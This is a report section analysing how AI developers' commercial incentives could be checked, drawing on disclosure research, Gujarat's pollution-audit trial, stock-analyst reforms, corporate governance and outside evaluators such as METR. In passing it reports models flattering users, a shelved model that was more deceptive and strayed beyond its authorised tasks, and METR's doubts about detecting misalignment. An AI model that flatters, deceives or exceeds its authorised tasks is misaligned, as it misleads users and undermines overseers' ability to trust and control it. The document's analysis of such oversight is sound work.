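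Whether disclosure changed a developer's conduct would depend partly on what the developer had to disclose. An AI company needs revenue, so when it discloses that it earns money from subscriptions or advertising, it is in a similar position to the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment, who couldn't avoid their conflict of interest. But the company can decide not to use return visits to choose between versions, much as advisers in the second experiment could refuse the conflicted payment. If OpenAI had been required to disclose how it chose between versions before its April 2025 launch, it would have had to publish the higher return rate alongside its testers' doubts and its lack of a test for sycophancy. Managers might then have delayed the launch until they had such a test.

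The comparison with those advisers is imperfect, because they knew which payment created the conflict. A team that sincerely believes return visits prove usefulness would see no conflict to avoid, and might publish the figure proudly. Companies should therefore disclose facts, such as the runner-up's scores, rather than their opinion of whether they have a conflict. Collecting those facts could also reduce bias, since negotiators in a legal dispute became less biased when they had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

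Companies may also find ways around disclosure rules. Cain's dissertation warns that compulsory disclosure can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even when this leaves them worse off. A developer required to report any reward based on thumbs-up ratings could train a separate program to predict those ratings, use that program's scores as the reward instead, and report that it no longer trains on users' feedback. Engineers might not see this as evasion if the new method also worked better. The public could not tell from the report, because only the company's employees could compare it with the training records.

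## Independent checks and company structure

An outside auditor with access to the training records could make that comparison. In most industries, though, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. A randomised trial in India tested what happens when the company does neither.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has made its dirtier factories submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

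Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the state's regulator at 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
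- Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate its audits were. Auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it, but 59% were over the limit in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

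The reform cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. These auditors changed their reports when the terms of the work changed, whereas the Canadian financial advisers had brought their beliefs with them into the job.

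The factories then cut their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is because accurate reports changed behaviour where they were likely to lead to penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated effect.

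Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports no results from the statewide scheme, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted once auditors and factories had years to find ways around the scheme.

### What could carry over to AI

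Each part of the reform has a plausible equivalent for AI developers:

| Part of the reform | What it makes harder | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | A public body picks the evaluator |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Rewarding a favourable report | Developers pay into a fund in proportion to revenue |
| Unannounced repeat readings | Inventing or neglecting measurements | A second team repeats some of the tests on the public product |
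| Extra pay for accuracy | Habitual leniency | Evaluators earn more when the second team gets the same results |

Independent checks would be easy to fund. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 0.1% levy would raise about $27 million a quarter from those two companies alone.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. An auditor on a generous fee might keep the money and measure nothing unless somebody checks, and checking does little good if factories can still choose the most lenient auditor. The only evidence on the effect of a single part comes from the start of the second year, when reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that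 a developer that adopted only the cheapest part, such as a published list of approved evaluators, should not expect Gujarat's results.

A bigger difference is that many of Gujarat's auditors must have known their reports were false, so the trial is strong evidence about dishonest reporting but weaker evidence about sincere bias. Still, repeat tests can catch a wrong result whether or not the evaluator believed it. Random assignment also addresses the partisanship that remained under a flat fee in the Pittsburgh experiment, because an evaluator whom a public body assigns to a developer this year and to its rival next year has less reason to take a side.

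AI behaviour is also harder to measure than factory smoke, because the law limits the particles a chimney can emit but nobody has set a limit for flattery. A second team checking an audit would have to test the same version of the model soon after the first team, since one audit of GPT-5 got the opposite results to a similar test two months earlier. The second team would also have to use the public website, because a developer could supply a specially tuned model for testing, as Meta did for LM Arena. Gujarat's factories had a similar opportunity, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day.

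There are few qualified evaluators, and each would need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work like financial auditing, where an auditor has to learn a client's books. Longer assignments save effort but give the evaluator more time to become attached to the developer.

### Stock analysts and their banks

A less drastic remedy keeps the judges employed by the company but separates them from the people who bring in revenue. Evidence on this remedy comes from investment banks, where analysts advise investors on which shares to buy while investment bankers earn fees from the companies that issue the shares. In April 2003, American regulators settled with ten of the largest firms over accusations that banking business had corrupted their analysts' advice. The settlement required the firms to keep the two departments apart.

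After the crackdown, analysts still favoured their banks' clients, but less than before. CFO's *Has New York State Attorney General Eliot put the fear of prosecution* (2004) reports an early study in which affiliated analysts were 21% more optimistic than unaffiliated ones before the crackdown and 13% more optimistic after it.

*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) later compared the banks that regulators had sanctioned in the settlement with banks outside it. Bias fell substantially at the sanctioned banks. Affiliated analysts at the other banks were biased both before and after the settlement, even though new rules on conflicts of interest had applied to practically every analyst since July 2002.

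Separating the departments may account for only part of the improvement, because regulators did not choose the ten firms at random. The worst offenders had the most room to improve, and they had just been through a public scandal. Regulators also later relaxed some of the provisions, according to Wu, Wilson and Wu in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias in Affiliated Analyst*.

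A credit rating agency provides a smaller example of the same idea. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which the agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An AI company could likewise give a model's final tests to staff who have no growth target and do not work on the product.

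### Tests that can stop a launch

Until April 2025, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company was also extending its tests for deception and made-up facts, but used these more to track progress than to stop a release. After the GPT-4o failure, it promised to treat deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

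This rule addresses the step that went wrong with GPT-4o, when managers gave good metrics more weight than a vague unease. But OpenAI still writes the tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether an impression is serious enough to count.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

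That was a costly decision for a company already short of its revenue targets, and it is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch under commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about distortion, because business customers don't want a deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had the same reason to protect its reputation as to uphold its safety standards. A harder test would be a model that fails on sycophancy but that users love and return to more often. The wait was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

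A blocking test can also let a bad model through without anyone overruling it. Suppose a company refuses to launch any model that flatters users in more than 5% of conversations, and it tests each candidate on 400 conversations. A model with a true rate of 6% has a bit less than a one in four chance of passing by luck. If the team tries five such candidates, there is a nearly three in four chance that at least one passes. Everyone involved can believe that the model they launch has met the standard. The remedy is to retest the passing model on new conversations, preferably written by another team.

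No study has measured whether launch-blocking tests make a developer's models less distorted overall. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but OpenAI had also changed its training, so the tests may not explain the improvement.

### Rules against favouring the developer

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, requires Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising someone. Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec from 2025 similarly barred its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

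Such rules address a direct form of commercial influence, in which a model promotes its maker's products or softens criticism of the company. They also give staff something definite to cite when they object to a change. But the company can change its own rules, as OpenAI did in October 2026 when it reorganised its Model Spec around five broad values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

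OpenAI had a rule against flattery but still released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and no test measured whether the model followed the rule. A rule against self-promotion also needs a test, such as the audit in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*.

The rule about what a model should say about its developer would not cover less obvious ways that commercial incentives can distort its behaviour. A model can agree too readily with its users or steer conversations towards shopping without mentioning its developer. A manager can also pick the more commercial of two equally popular versions without breaking any rule about what the model should say.

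### Who controls the company

As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must weigh profit against its public purpose, so its directors can turn down revenue. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense.

The duty is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware statute, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, so a user who gets bad advice from a chatbot cannot sue on that basis. Being a public benefit corporation also does not by itself explain why Claude carries no advertising and ChatGPT does, because OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation too.

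Anthropic has created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees no investor appoints. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and public policy. They have less reason than anyone else with formal power over the company to see a profitable model as a good one.

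The trustees' power, however, is limited to choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. A decision like the one to launch GPT-4o's flattering update would never come before the trustees. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The committee is closer to such decisions, but it too would depend on what managers told it.

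The Trust has not always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October 2026 one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. During those months the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the Trust's appointees were not a majority. The chief executive was normally entitled to break a tie.

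Anthropic's seven co-founders have the next largest say. A company they own holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found no such share in the first draft of the prospectus. Anthropic added it later, with no time limit.

This arrangement protects the company from outside investors who might press for quick profits, but the founders' own financial interest could still influence them. According to Financial Express, each founder held between 241 and 246 million ordinary shares at the end of September. At the price of November's share sale, each holding would be worth about $20 billion. The founders may care far more about their mission than about the money, but the experiments on self-serving bias give no reason to think this would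 make their judgement neutral.

According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the trustees act badly. The required majority was to grow over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees know the technology better than any trustee, but many own shares, and those who doubt the company's course are more likely to have left.

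OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that appoints the company's board. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, a safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's trustees have no power this strong. But the Foundation also held about a quarter of the company's shares after the restructuring. It can give more to charity when those shares rise in value, so it has a well-intentioned reason to want the company to profit.

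Fortune (2026) describes a paper that judges Anthropic's structure to be better than OpenAI's but argues that neither company has resolved the tension between mission and money. Fortune also quotes a scholar who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement if the structure got in the way of a share sale. OpenAI cannot remove this check without their consent.

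Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because of the company's public duty, but the shares rose sharply on their first day. Buyers may admire the mission or expect it to cost them little.

Nobody has shown that a trust or a public benefit charter changes how an AI model behaves. Claude 4.5 Opus resisted promoting sponsored flights better than its main rivals, but Anthropic differs from its competitors in its staff, customers and training methods as well as its charter. Convincing evidence would be a documented case of trustees or directors stopping something profitable that managers wanted to do.

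### Evaluators from outside

An outside evaluator can check a developer's conclusions without relying on the developer for a salary. The evaluator's independence depends on what it can see, who pays it and whether it can publish results the developer dislikes.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

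METR's review shows that an evaluator can publicly criticise a developer that has given it access. The access mattered because Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a reader of the public version would have concluded.

METR still lacks most of what made Gujarat's auditors independent. No public body assigned it to Anthropic, no second team repeats its work, and a developer that dislikes a review can share less the next time. Lessig's idea of dependence applies to access as well as to money. METR may resist that pressure, as its October review suggests, but evaluators who need developers' cooperation could become more lenient as a group without any of them deciding to.

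Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile this reliance can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. The Associated Press reported both accounts.

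Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct without the investigation's evidence. An employee with good motives can still mishandle a company's legitimate secrets. A company can also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it, even if its managers sincerely see only the breach. The researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if the company's account is correct, because other employees have to guess what is safe to say. A written agreement between developer and evaluator could reduce the guesswork by listing what staff may discuss and naming someone outside the company to settle disputes.

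METR's review focused on catastrophic risks, as does much of the formal cooperation between developers and evaluators. Outsiders scrutinize a developer's choice between a frank version of a system and a flattering one far less, although it would be easier to test. Evaluators would need both versions and the results that managers saw when they chose.

### Rivals and antitrust law

A developer that adopted every check described so far could still lose customers to one that adopted none, as the careful developer did in the earlier example of twenty candidate updates. If its rival had also been required to choose updates by their benefit to users, the two developers would have had equal return rates, and the careful one would not have lost users to its rival.

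Anthropic seems to see its own position similarly. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If the company believes both things, it has a reason to want restraint but also a reason not to slow down first.

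Developers could agree among themselves to show restraint, but antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

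Both may be right about different kinds of cooperation. If companies agree to publish results from the same sycophancy test, they can still compete on those results, and customers learn more. An agreement to delay new models, or to stop choosing between versions by how often users return, restricts what companies offer and is easier to challenge under antitrust law. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because companies could use an exemption meant for safety to protect their profits.

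A law that binds every developer avoids the problem, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than making a deal with one another. The law could require a public body to assign evaluators and a levy to fund them, as in Gujarat, without specifying how a chatbot should talk. Current laws in California and New York focus on catastrophes and would need to be extended.

No independent check for commercial distortion in AI has a track record to judge. Evidence from stock analysts and from factories in Gujarat suggests that such a check would work only if developers expected a substantial penalty when an evaluator found that they had launched the more flattering version of a system. The penalty could be a delayed release, or a fine large enough to outweigh the subscriptions gained. Among stock analysts, bias persisted at the banks that were subject to the general rules but not to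 the settlement. In Gujarat, the factories that cut their pollution were the ones with the most to fear from an accurate report.
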